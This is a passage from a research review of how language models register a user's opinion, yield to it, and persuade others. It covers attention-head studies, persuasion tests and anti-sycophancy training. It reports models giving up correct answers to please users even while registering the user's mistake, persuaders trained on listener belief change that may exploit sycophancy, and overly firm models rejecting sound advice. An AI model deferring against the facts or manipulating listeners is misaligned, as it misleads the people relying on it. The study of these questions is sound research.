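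## How a model registers a listener's opinion and what it does with it

To agree or argue with a user, a model has to register the user's opinion. The shared-skills hypothesis would gain support if both behaviours used the same internal record of that opinion. Persuasion trials can't show whether they do, because they compare instructions and outcomes without examining the model's internal processing. Some researchers have begun to study that processing, but mostly in cases of agreement.

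A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activations are the numbers those layers compute. Attention heads are components within each layer that move information between positions in the text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the activations, such as which answer a user favours. Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model does without it.

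### The opinion arrives before the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. Each question had a plain version and a version in which the user named a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". The analysis kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion and incorrectly with it. Of the questions Llama reliably answered correctly on its own, 32.8% had at least one wrong opinion that could change its answer.

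To find where the opinion took effect, the researchers used patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They replaced the activations at the end of the opinionated prompt with those from the plain prompt, one layer at a time. Let Δ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. The recovery at layer *l* is

$$R(l)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l)-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

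A value of 0 means that patching the layer changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the model's original preference.

For comparison, the researchers wrote prompts without an opinion and swapped the letters of two answers, for example moving the correct answer from D to B. Patching these prompts in Llama had almost no effect before layer 17 of 32, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. When the prompt contained an opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval.

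Patching individual heads showed that early "opinion heads" mattered when the user stated an opinion but not when the letters changed, while later "answer retrieval heads" mattered in both cases. Probes could read the user's wrong answer from the opinion heads much better than the correct answer. Patching four opinion heads in Llama cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100%, which the selection of questions guaranteed, to 13.5%. Patching ten heads cut it to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

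Ablation is cruder because it removes everything a head does. The table shows the largest effects, in percentage points, of ablating any single opinion head.

| Model | Gain in accuracy when the user is wrong | Loss in accuracy with no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | up to 44 | at most 6 |
| Mistral 7B | up to 16.0 | at most 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | up to 17.8 | at most 5.3 |

Ablating a small set of attention heads together removed most of Llama's sycophantic agreement while only slightly reducing its plain accuracy. But that accuracy was measured only on short factual questions the model could already answer, so the effect on other abilities is unknown. The stated opinions were also always false. Without these heads, the model might ignore correct opinions too and lose useful information.

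### Does the signal represent what the user believes?

Eight of Llama's top ten opinion heads were the same when the questions had no answer choices, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described an answer without naming it (for hydrogen, "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars"), so these heads do more than copy a letter. Moving their output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving the output of answer retrieval heads did. Chen, Ying and colleagues infer that opinion heads carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, and that later layers use it to look up the answer in the prompt.

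A model can point to an answer without representing anyone's belief in it. When the researchers tested a version of Llama without post-training, they replaced "I believe the answer is" with "The answer is", and seven of the ten strongest early heads matched those in the post-trained version. These heads may therefore respond to any answer the prompt asserts, regardless of who believes it. A prompt in which the user rejects a stranger's opinion would help show whether the heads represent the user's belief or only point to a stated answer.

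*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "They believe" and disturbed the activations more in deeper layers. The user's claimed expertise had a negligible effect. A model that treated the opinion as evidence should give an expert's opinion more weight, so the response looks more like deference than an estimate of what the user knows.

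Post-training seems to have amplified an existing response to stated opinions. The ten strongest opinion heads in post-trained Llama had an average effect of 0.116 on the recovery scale, up from 0.051 for the same heads before post-training, while the answer retrieval heads barely changed. This comparison can't separate the effect of approval training from the effects of other kinds of post-training. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) similarly traces a model's conformity with other AI agents to its middle layers, and finds the same conformity in models without post-training, across four families.

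When a user asked only "Are you sure?" and suggested no answer, only four of Llama's top ten heads matched the opinion heads. Several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it. Giving way to a named opinion and giving way to doubt therefore seem to depend on partly different components, and removing one tendency may leave the other in place. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also studied reversals after a challenge. According to Chen, Ying and colleagues, it detected them from a small set of heads and reduced them by adjusting activations.

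### A few heads or a single matrix

Noël's *Belief Without Justification*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, locates sycophancy in a different kind of component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP in each layer transforms the activations at each position using large grids of numbers called weight matrices. In ten of eleven open models, weakening the dominant pattern in a single MLP matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening the pattern raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reports that weakening the pattern strongly also affected other capabilities, although one small Gemma model became less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

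Both accounts hold that changing a small part of a model can greatly reduce its deference, but they disagree about which part. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared attention heads with MLPs in four model families and found that a few heads explained most of the change in answers, while MLPs contributed much less. Mistral 7B is also a problem for the single-matrix account. It was the one model where Noël's single-matrix edit failed, yet patching ten attention heads removed most of its sycophantic answers.

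The two findings could still describe different stages of the same process. Noël's edit changes how the model processes every word, including the user's statement, so the matrix may shape the opinion before the heads pass it on. Or it may later affect what the model does with the opinion. Researchers could check by editing the matrix and testing whether a probe can still read the user's answer from the opinion heads.

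*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives reason for caution about any claim to have found a single location for sycophancy in a model. Adding certain activation patterns to a neutral run reproduced most of the sycophantic shift, but removing the same patterns from a sycophantic run changed behaviour by less than 7%. A model can evidently produce the same behaviour in several ways, so a component that can cause sycophancy may not be necessary for it.

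### Taking in an opinion without yielding to it

Chen, Ying and colleagues show that a model registers a listener's opinion before the opinion biases its answer, but they analysed only cases in which the model gave in. Their ablation also removes the opinion to stop the model from giving in. To show that a model can register an opinion without giving in, an experiment has to leave the early signal of the opinion in place and block its effect on the answer.

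Sun and colleagues studied a related case, in which models read passages arguing for a wrong answer. They found early attention heads that responded to key words in the passage and later "decision heads" that copied whichever option they attended to. They then trained a small correction to the decision heads alone. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points, and the models kept about 95% to 96% of their correct answers on prompts without persuasion. The correction left the earlier layers unchanged, so they still carried the information that had misled the model. However, the passages were not a user's opinions, and the models only had to choose a letter.

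*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) distinguishes a model's agreement with a user from its internal signal that a statement is false. In twelve open models, the attention heads carrying that signal stayed active while the model agreed with a user's mistake. Silencing these heads in a small Gemma model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy, which went from 69% to 70%. Sycophancy fell tenfold between two releases of Llama, but the heads remained. So a model may register that a user is mistaken whether or not it points out the mistake. A model trying to persuade the user could use that information. However, persuasion trials often use questions with no factual answer, and on such questions the same heads wrote their signal in an unrelated direction.

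### What models register about someone they might persuade

Work on persuasion has mostly used probes to read activations, without changing them. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to detect the listener's personality, the persuader's strategy and whether the listener had been persuaded. In synthetic conversations, the probes separated successful from failed persuasion perfectly by the second-to-last turn. In conversations between people about giving to charity, they did best around the middle, where most of the persuasion took place.

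The probes also made mistakes. After one person refused to donate, the estimated chance of persuasion rose again when the two speakers exchanged friendly goodbyes, apparently because the probe had learned to respond partly to pleasantness. Llama was only reading transcripts of other parties' conversations, so the results show that its activations contain information about the listener, but not that a model uses this information when it chooses what to argue.

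Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, gave a persuader an explicit model of its opponent. Before each message, the persuader listed three likely objections to its claim. A separate classifier then estimated from the conversation how strongly the listener agreed with each one, and the persuader received these estimates in its prompt. Training rewarded it for raising the listener's agreement *S*, measured from 0 to 1:

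$$r=\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{1-S_{\text{before}}}$$

This is the user's share of the gap from the opening section, with the persuader's position fixed at 1. When agreement fell, the denominator was the value of *S* before the message. The table shows the average percentage-point rise in agreement over a whole conversation.

| Persuader | No persuasion training | Trained without the opponent model | Trained with it |
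|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.76 | 14.60 | 17.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.37 | 21.76 | 24.35 |

Han and colleagues report a 26.14% gain from the opponent model, but the gain calculated from these averages is about 20% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. The gain also depended on the listener. With Llama 3.1 as the listener, the Qwen persuader did worse with the opponent model than without it on all three sets of topics.

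Knowing which objections the listener held seems to have mattered most. With the listener used in training, the Qwen persuader averaged 19.2 points with the full system, 14.7 with ordinary persuasion training, and 11.9 with the list of objections alone. Replacing the classifier's estimates with the listener's true ratings added almost nothing. Training was also necessary, since giving the same information to an untrained GPT-4o raised its score only from 10.2 to 11.7. The need for training may help explain why personal data added so little in the large trials with people, although some of the models in those trials had also been trained with it.

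ToMAP's listeners were all language models instructed to start out opposed. Human experts read 100 of the conversations, and their judgment of the listener's final view matched the listener's own rating in 78% of cases. This agreement supports the ratings but doesn't show that the arguments would persuade people. Models can also yield for the reasons described above, so a persuader trained against them may learn to exploit their sycophancy.

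Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also tested people in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and human persuaders each tried to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. The listener lacked some of the facts, and the persuader had to decide which to reveal. In some games the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, and in others the persuader had to ask about it or infer it. The percentages show how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

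| Listener | o3, listener's views hidden | o3, views shown | Human, views hidden | Human, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

The bot revealed its views only when asked, and it changed its choice only when the right facts made another proposal better for it. To persuade the bot, o3 had to find out those views, and it was poor at doing so. It did far better with people, even though in the hidden games with assigned values it asked about the listener's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game on average. Some people volunteered what they wanted, and others may have responded to the arguments in general.

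When people used their own values, showing o3 their views raised its success rate from 43% to 94%, but the 94% comes from only 18 games, of which o3 won 17, and the difference wasn't significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. When people were assigned values, the rate rose from 51% to 66%, which could easily be chance. Modelling the listener can therefore matter a lot when success depends on revealing particular facts, but o3 could often persuade people without doing much of it.

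### The missing test

It is still a conjecture that a persuader uses the same internal record of a user's opinion that leads a model to agree. ToMAP can't support it, because a classifier outside the persuader estimated the listener's views. The opinion heads might also carry too little information to help a persuader, which needs to know both that a user opposes the driving charge and why.

None of these studies removed the components that make a model yield to a user's opinion and then measured how well the model persuaded. The nearest precedent is *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), which altered the activations of negotiating agents. This changed the agents' style, including how often they apologised and made indirect requests, but did not significantly change how often they reached agreement or the price. However, the experiment did not target deference to an opinion.

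A direct test could use Llama 3.1, where researchers have already located the opinion heads. The model would argue for an assigned position with users who start by stating the opposite view. One version would have its opinion heads ablated. A second would keep them but have its later heads corrected, with a method like Sun and colleagues', so that the user's opinion no longer pulled the model's answer toward it. A third would have random heads from the same layers ablated, to show how much ablating any heads harms persuasion.

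The experiment would measure how far the users' and the model's positions each moved. If the first two versions yielded equally little but the one without opinion heads persuaded fewer people, the registered opinion would be contributing to persuasion. If the version with the correction persuaded more people than the unaltered model, yielding would have been interfering with persuasion. The researchers would also have to check that praise and warmth stayed the same. This may be feasible, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as separable behaviours inside the model.

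The main difficulty is that Chen, Ying and colleagues mapped the opinion heads just before a one-word or one-letter answer. A persuasive message takes hundreds of words, and the model can draw on the user's statement again at each one, perhaps through other heads. Researchers could use patching as a more specific check before any trial with people. They could take the opinion heads' output from a conversation with a supporter of the driving charge and insert it throughout the model's reply to an opponent. If the model relies on those heads when persuading, it should start arguing as though the opponent already supported the charge.

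## Whether models that give way easily are weaker persuaders

A link between yielding and persuading should also appear in models' behavior, so researchers can test for it without examining activations. They can have the same model argue for a claim in some conversations and listen to another model's arguments in others. The interference hypothesis predicts that models that give way easily as listeners will be worse persuaders, the shared-skills hypothesis predicts that they will be better, and the independence hypothesis predicts no relationship.

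### Models that take turns arguing and listening

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had five models argue in every possible pairing, including each model with itself. The models argued about 961 claims on matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions.

The listener speaks first, giving its view of the claim and a rating from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). In the longer version of the test, the persuader then gets up to four messages, and the listener rates the claim again as it replies. After a last prompt restating the claim, the listener gives its final decision. The persuader is instructed to argue for the claim whatever it thinks and not to switch sides. The listener is instructed to be sensible and is allowed to change its rating.

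The score for a conversation works like the reward that trained the persuader in *ToMAP*, except that full support is now 5. A listener that goes from 2 to 4 has covered two thirds of the distance to full support, so the score is 0.67. Falls have a different denominator, so a drop from 2 to 1 scores −1, which cancels three conversations in which a listener rose from 2 to 3. A model's persuasiveness is its average score when it argues, and its susceptibility is the average score when it listens.

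Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both did about 30% better than Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. But GPT-4o resisted false claims over 50% more than Llama did, which suggests that a model's persuasiveness is independent of how easily it gives way. GPT-4o was firm only about facts, and in the longer conversations about opinions it gave way more easily than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

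At the extremes, models that give way easily do seem to be weaker persuaders. Claude 3 Haiku was the least persuasive model in the longer conversations about opinions and also the most easily persuaded. When Bozdag and colleagues added four newer models, OpenAI's o4-mini was both the best persuader and the hardest to persuade, for both opinions and false claims.

In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) paired eight models over 100 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. One model chose between two actions, another argued for the action the first had rejected, and the first then chose again. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their decisions in almost half of the dilemmas, while most of the others usually kept theirs. The models differed far less in how well they persuaded others than in how easily they were persuaded.

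This result is also evidence that how easily a model gives way is independent of how well it persuades. If giving way easily made a model much worse or much better at persuading, the persuaders' scores should have varied as widely as the listeners'. A weaker link could have gone unnoticed, because susceptibility can't predict much when the persuaders hardly differ. Firm listeners also reduce the differences between persuaders' scores, since good and bad arguments both score zero with a listener that never moves.

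*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis (Roy, 2025), instead suggests that the most easily persuaded model may also be the most persuasive. Roy gave nine open models fictional personas and had them debate propagandistic statements as "convincers" and "skeptics". For a follow-up test of bias, Roy used one model, Mistral-Nemo, and calls it the most persuadable model in one place and the top persuader in another. If both descriptions are right, the same model leads in both roles, as the shared-skills hypothesis would predict, but this is only one model. The measure of persuasion also fits the question poorly. Roy compared the skeptic's beliefs before and after using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a skeptic that becomes more opposed to a statement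 counts as persuaded, and so does one whose answers are merely erratic.

| Comparison | As persuader | As listener | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, false claims (Bozdag) | About equal | GPT-4o over 50% more resistant | Independence |
| Claude 3 Haiku, opinions (Bozdag) | Least persuasive | Most easily persuaded | Interference |
| o4-mini, opinions and false claims (Bozdag) | Most persuasive | Hardest to persuade | Interference |
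| Eight models, moral dilemmas (Huang) | Small differences | Large differences | Independence |
| Mistral-Nemo, propaganda (Roy) | Called the top persuader | Called the most persuadable | Shared skills |

### What else could link the two scores

Each hypothesis has some support in the table, but the samples are too small to distinguish between them. With five models, a rank correlation of 0.9 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in twelve. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. The models also differ in size, training data and post-training, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that giving way easily makes a model less persuasive.

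General capability is the most obvious rival explanation. A more capable model may both write better arguments and recognize bad ones, which would make the best persuaders the hardest to persuade even if neither trait affected the other. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published persuasion tests, including an adapted version of the opinion test from *Persuade Me if You Can*, on the same fifteen models. The opinion test's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the models' scores for general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the highest of the nine. If resistance correlated with capability at a hypothetical 0.6, persuasiveness and resistance would correlate at about 0.54 with no direct link between them. The rows for o4-mini and Claude 3 Haiku are what one would expect if capability explained both traits.

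The choice of test matters even more than this suggests. The eight reliable tests had an average rank correlation of 0.25 with one another, which fell to zero among the five most advanced models. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. On the False Claim test, which asks a model to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer, more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.57. If capable models are also the hardest to persuade, two researchers could draw opposite conclusions about interference from the same fifteen models. One using the opinion test would find that firm models persuade best, and one using False Claim would find that they persuade worst.

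Some tests also create a link between how easily a model gives way and how persuasive it appears. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that in three of the nine original designs, each model had to persuade a copy of itself, so a stubborn model looked like a bad persuader because its listener was stubborn too. They replaced the copies with one fixed listener, GPT-4.1-mini. Bozdag and colleagues mostly avoid the problem too, because they pair every persuader with the same five listeners.

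The susceptibility scores are also hard to interpret. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, note that a model abandons a correct answer only when the pressure outweighs its initial preference for the truth. A low rate of changed answers can therefore mean that pressure has little effect on the model, or that the model was very confident to begin with. GPT-4o may resist false claims mostly because it is confident about the facts, which would fit its greater flexibility about opinions. In the moral dilemmas, susceptibility also varied with the subject. Arguments from Llama-3.1-70B shifted the probability of Claude 3 Haiku's choices by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous dilemmas and only 0.06 in clear-cut ones.

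Part of Llama's apparent gullibility may also come from faulty ratings. After the final rating, Bozdag and colleagues asked the listener a multiple-choice question about its stance on the claim exactly as stated. On false claims, the two answers fell on the same side 92% of the time for GPT-4o but only 69% of the time for Llama-3.3-70B. In one conversation, Llama reported complete support for the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, explaining that the claim could be a useful teaching tool, as a humorous exaggeration followed by the facts. Mistakes like this inflate the difference between Llama and GPT-4o, and the case for independence depends on that difference.

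All the listeners in these comparisons are models. Twelve graduate students read 125 of Bozdag and colleagues' conversations and judged whether the listener agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgments matched the listener's own rating 76% of the time. That supports the ratings as a record of what the listener expressed, but a model may change its position for reasons that wouldn't persuade a person. The only check against human listeners is that three Claude models ranked in the same order of persuasiveness as in an earlier experiment with people.

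### Holding a position and arguing for it

A persuader has to keep defending its assigned position when the listener pushes back, and its arguments have to be good enough to shift the listener's view. The comparisons treat these as one ability. A susceptible model can fail at the first, because once it adopts the listener's view it has stopped trying to persuade, however good its opening argument was. Whether susceptibility also makes a model's arguments worse is a separate question.

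In one of Bozdag and colleagues' transcripts, Claude 3 Haiku is assigned to persuade Llama-3.3-70B that a watched pot never boils. Haiku first argues that time seems to slow down when we wait for something. Llama replies that this changes how the wait feels but doesn't stop the water boiling. Haiku then concedes that the claim is "too absolute" and proposes instead that a watched pot *feels* slower. Llama's rating rises to complete support, but returns to complete opposition when the final prompt restates the original claim.

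Bozdag and colleagues found that listeners' support for false claims fell at the final decision with every persuader, which they attribute to stronger listeners winning over weaker persuaders. They think the same process explains why Haiku, which had been instructed not to switch sides, did unexpectedly well at persuading models of false claims. If so, the test can count a persuader's surrender as success, which would hide any interference between giving way and persuading. The final prompt partly corrects for this by restating the claim, but a listener still responding to the softened version may keep its high rating.

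The watched pot example shows that yielding can ruin an attempt to persuade, but not that yielding made Haiku a weak persuader in general. Bozdag and colleagues also ran a short version of the test, in which the persuader sends one message and has little opportunity to give way. All the persuaders did better with more messages, but their order stayed about the same, with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o ahead and Haiku behind. If Haiku's main weakness had been giving way under repeated objections, it should have fallen further behind in the longer conversations. The problem seems to have been mostly that its arguments were weak.

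The False Claim test separates the two parts more cleanly, although what stops a model from defending its position there is reluctance to mislead, with no listener pushing back. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused the task outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim it was supposed to support. In the paragraphs that did support the claim, it misled the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If the corrections never misled anyone, its overall success rate would be about

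$$0.36\times 0.91\approx 0.33$$

A model of median skill that always did as asked would score 0.63. GPT-5.6 Sol would look about half as persuasive, though it argues considerably better. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that persuasion scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so. Giving way to a listener should lower a score just as unwillingness does, and an overall average doesn't show which of the two happened.

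Bozdag and colleagues had the persuader privately rate its own support for the claim after every message, without showing the listener the ratings. They found that most models persuade better when they agree with what they are arguing, much as Carro and colleagues found in debates between models. The same ratings could also be used to test for interference within a conversation, by checking whether a drop in the persuader's support after the listener's second reply is followed by a message that moves the listener less than usual. This compares each model with itself, so differences in capability between models can't explain the result. Weak claims would still be a problem, since they lose the persuader's support and the listener's at the same time, but comparing conversations about the same claim would mostly solve it.

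### Training a model to give way less

Changing how readily a model yields, while changing as little else as possible, gives better evidence than any comparison between different models. Several teams have done this, usually to make a model that gives right answers under pressure. The training therefore rewards correct responses to other people's arguments, regardless of whether the model wins approval or changes anyone else's beliefs.

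Holistic DPO, a training method from the DuET-PD project, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and adjusts it to make the better one in each pair more likely. Training a model only on examples where it should stand firm could teach it never to change its answer, so Holistic DPO also includes examples where someone corrects a real mistake. On safety questions, it raised one small model's accuracy under misleading pressure from 4.21% to 76.54%, which shows that training can greatly reduce even extreme susceptibility in a small model. This result concerns how the model responds to persuasion, not how well it persuades others.

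Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, used a similar mixture and also looked at discussions between a stronger and a weaker model. Before the training, the pair sometimes did as well as the stronger model and sometimes only as well as the weaker one, depending on which model answered first. After the training, the stronger model improved the weaker one's performance more consistently.

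Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring influence on somebody else, but it doesn't establish interference, in which a firmer model becomes a better persuader. The stronger model may only have stopped abandoning correct answers, or the weaker one may have learned to recognise them. Either change would improve the pair's results even if the stronger model argued no better. The partner was also a model, and the questions had correct answers, which gives the more accurate model an advantage it wouldn't have on a question like the driving charge.

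### The cost of standing firm

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how training against sycophancy affects a model's willingness to change its mind for good reasons. They distinguish *unsupported yielding*, in which a model drops a correct answer when the user names a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?", from *rational updating*, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a note with relevant evidence. For instance, a model that had credited a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky changed its answer to Max Bruch after reading a reference note about the piece.

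Ma and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), fact-checking (EX-FEVER) and arithmetic problems (AQuA). Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B yielded without good reason in 70.5% of cases on average and updated rationally in 60.7%. They then used DPO to make one version that resists pressure and another trained on both goals together. The table gives the changes for this model in percentage points, where a fall in yielding and a rise in updating are improvements.

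| Questions | Yielding, trained to resist | Updating, trained to resist | Yielding, trained on both | Updating, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist hurt it badly on fact-checking, where rational updating fell far more than unsupported yielding did. On obscure facts, however, both measures improved. Training on both goals mostly avoided the losses, though it made the model yield more on arithmetic. The trade-off is therefore common but not inevitable, and it depends on the questions as well as the method. Results for the other models were similarly mixed. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B yielded in only 17.1% of cases before training, and training it to resist backfired on all four sets.

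Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in three of the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B when it was trained to resist, which makes the pattern sound more uniform than it is. On TruthfulQA, updating fell by 3.0 points when the user presented the reference note as their own opinion, but didn't fall when the note was neutral.

Ma and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 MLP neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. This overlap may be partly due to the method. They identified both sets by comparing a conversation that had a second message with one that didn't, so any neuron that responds to follow-up messages in general would tend to appear in both.

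The October 2026 paper *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad) avoids that difficulty and reaches a similar conclusion. Without using examples of other sources, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that supported deference to a user's mistakes. After they set these weights to zero, the models deferred less to users and kept most of their general abilities. The models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and search tools, including when these sources were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, roughly a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples. Deference to users and responsiveness to reliable sources therefore rely on some of the same weights, but far from all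 of them.

Current commercial models show the same pattern in their observed behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 78% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in only 21%, so Opus 5 is far less sycophantic by the usual measure. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Sonnet 5 adopted it in 98% of cases and Opus 5 in only 27%. In half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 rejected a good deal of sound advice. *SycoBench-600* (2026), a test of seven assistants, warns conversely that a model willing to update can't necessarily tell good reasons from bad ones.

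### Would a firmer model persuade better?

Suppose a team trains a model to resist pressure and then has it defend the driving charge. A user objects that the last bus leaves the centre at seven. The original model might agree that the charge is a mistake. The trained model might ignore the objection and repeat that the charge will cut traffic. A good persuader would accept the point about the bus but keep defending the charge, explaining that the plan lets drivers in free after eight, which covers people who finish late.

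Ma and colleagues' results suggest that crude training against yielding could produce the second of these models. If it did, the training would help the model hold its position but weaken its arguments, and the two effects might cancel out, making yielding and persuasiveness look unrelated. This is conjecture, though, because correcting an answer after reading a note is a different task from answering an objection, and a model could lose some of one ability and keep the other. Ignoring objections also may not make a model much less persuasive. In the conversations about feminism, GPT-4o avoided most of its opponents' reasons when it argued the "too far" side and still moved people's opinions.

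In the weight-removal experiment, Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual deference shares a mechanism with social sycophancy. Training a model to be much firmer about facts could therefore leave it praising users as before. This would help an experimenter, because a change in persuasiveness would be less likely to come from a loss of warmth.

None of these projects tested how well its altered model persuades people. Ma and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues measured only how the models answered questions, the 76.54% from Holistic DPO measures the model's performance as a listener, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had models talk to other models. Ma and colleagues have already done the hard part of the missing experiment by developing a procedure for making versions of a model that differ in how they respond to pressure and evidence.

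A researcher could assign the same positions to the original model, the version trained to resist and the version trained on both goals, and have each try to persuade people who disagree. Some participants would read a single message that the model wrote before hearing from them, and others would have a full conversation. The single message measures how well a model argues when it has no opportunity to yield. If the version trained to resist did better than the original only in conversation, the benefit would come from holding its position. If it did worse with the single message, the training would have damaged its arguments in general. If it matched the original with the single message but fell behind in conversation while never conceding, it probably no longer responds well to what people tell it.

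The experiment would need another version of the model as a control, trained with DPO on examples unrelated to disagreement, because any extra training on short factual answers could make a model a duller conversationalist. It would also need topics on which the model's default position is known to be close to neutral. Otherwise, the model could seem firm when it was only arguing for its default position.

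## Training on approval compared with training on belief change

The projects that made models firmer rewarded them for correct answers. Approval training instead rewards them for high ratings, and some researchers have rewarded them for how far they move a listener's opinion. If approval training makes a model less persuasive, the difference between rewarding ratings and rewarding opinion change should explain why.

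### What each signal rewards

A response can earn approval by agreeing with the user, by being right, or by seeming right. It earns a reward for belief change only if the listener moves toward the chosen position.

Suppose a developer wants a model to raise its users' support for the driving charge, which starts at 2 out of 10 for every user. In this invented table, approval is the user's rating of the response out of 10, and movement is the change in the user's support for the charge. For simplicity, agreement causes no movement, although in practice it can harden a view.

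| User | Approval if the model agrees | Approval if it argues | Movement if it agrees | Movement if it argues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants backing | 9 | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| Wants the right answer | 5 | 8 | 0 | +3 |
| Digs in when contradicted | 9 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Training on approval rewards a model for arguing only with the user who wants the right answer. Training on belief change also rewards it for arguing with the user who wants backing. But it rewards the model for agreeing with the user who digs in, because an argument would push them further away.

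Suppose 60% of users want agreement, 30% want the right answer and 10% resist correction. A model that can't tell them apart has an average approval score of 7.8 if it always agrees and 4.4 if it always argues. Its average belief-change score is 0 if it always agrees and 1.4 if it always argues. Being able to tell users apart raises the best approval score from 7.8 to 8.7 and the best belief-change score from 1.4 to 1.5. Modelling the listener therefore improves the best score under both training signals, as the shared-skills hypothesis requires.

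Training on approval can give a model less practice at arguing than training on belief change. The model that reads its users well argues with 30% of them if it is trained on approval and with 90% if it is trained on belief change. The 30% are the people who welcome an argument, so approval training gives the model no practice with people who resist. This lack of practice could cause interference even if approval training damaged none of the model's skills.

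Real people's ratings of persuasiveness can also differ from how much their opinions change. In the spoken debates about feminism, participants rated the more flattering conversations as more persuasive, but there was no sign that their opinions had changed more. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn to favour flattery, while training on the opinion changes would do little to encourage this.

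### How much of the agreement comes from approval training

The usual explanation is that models learn to agree with users from training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. After learning to predict text, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, where they imitated example responses, and then preference training, where they learned from pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows their sycophancy scores, in per cent, before and after preference training.

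| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

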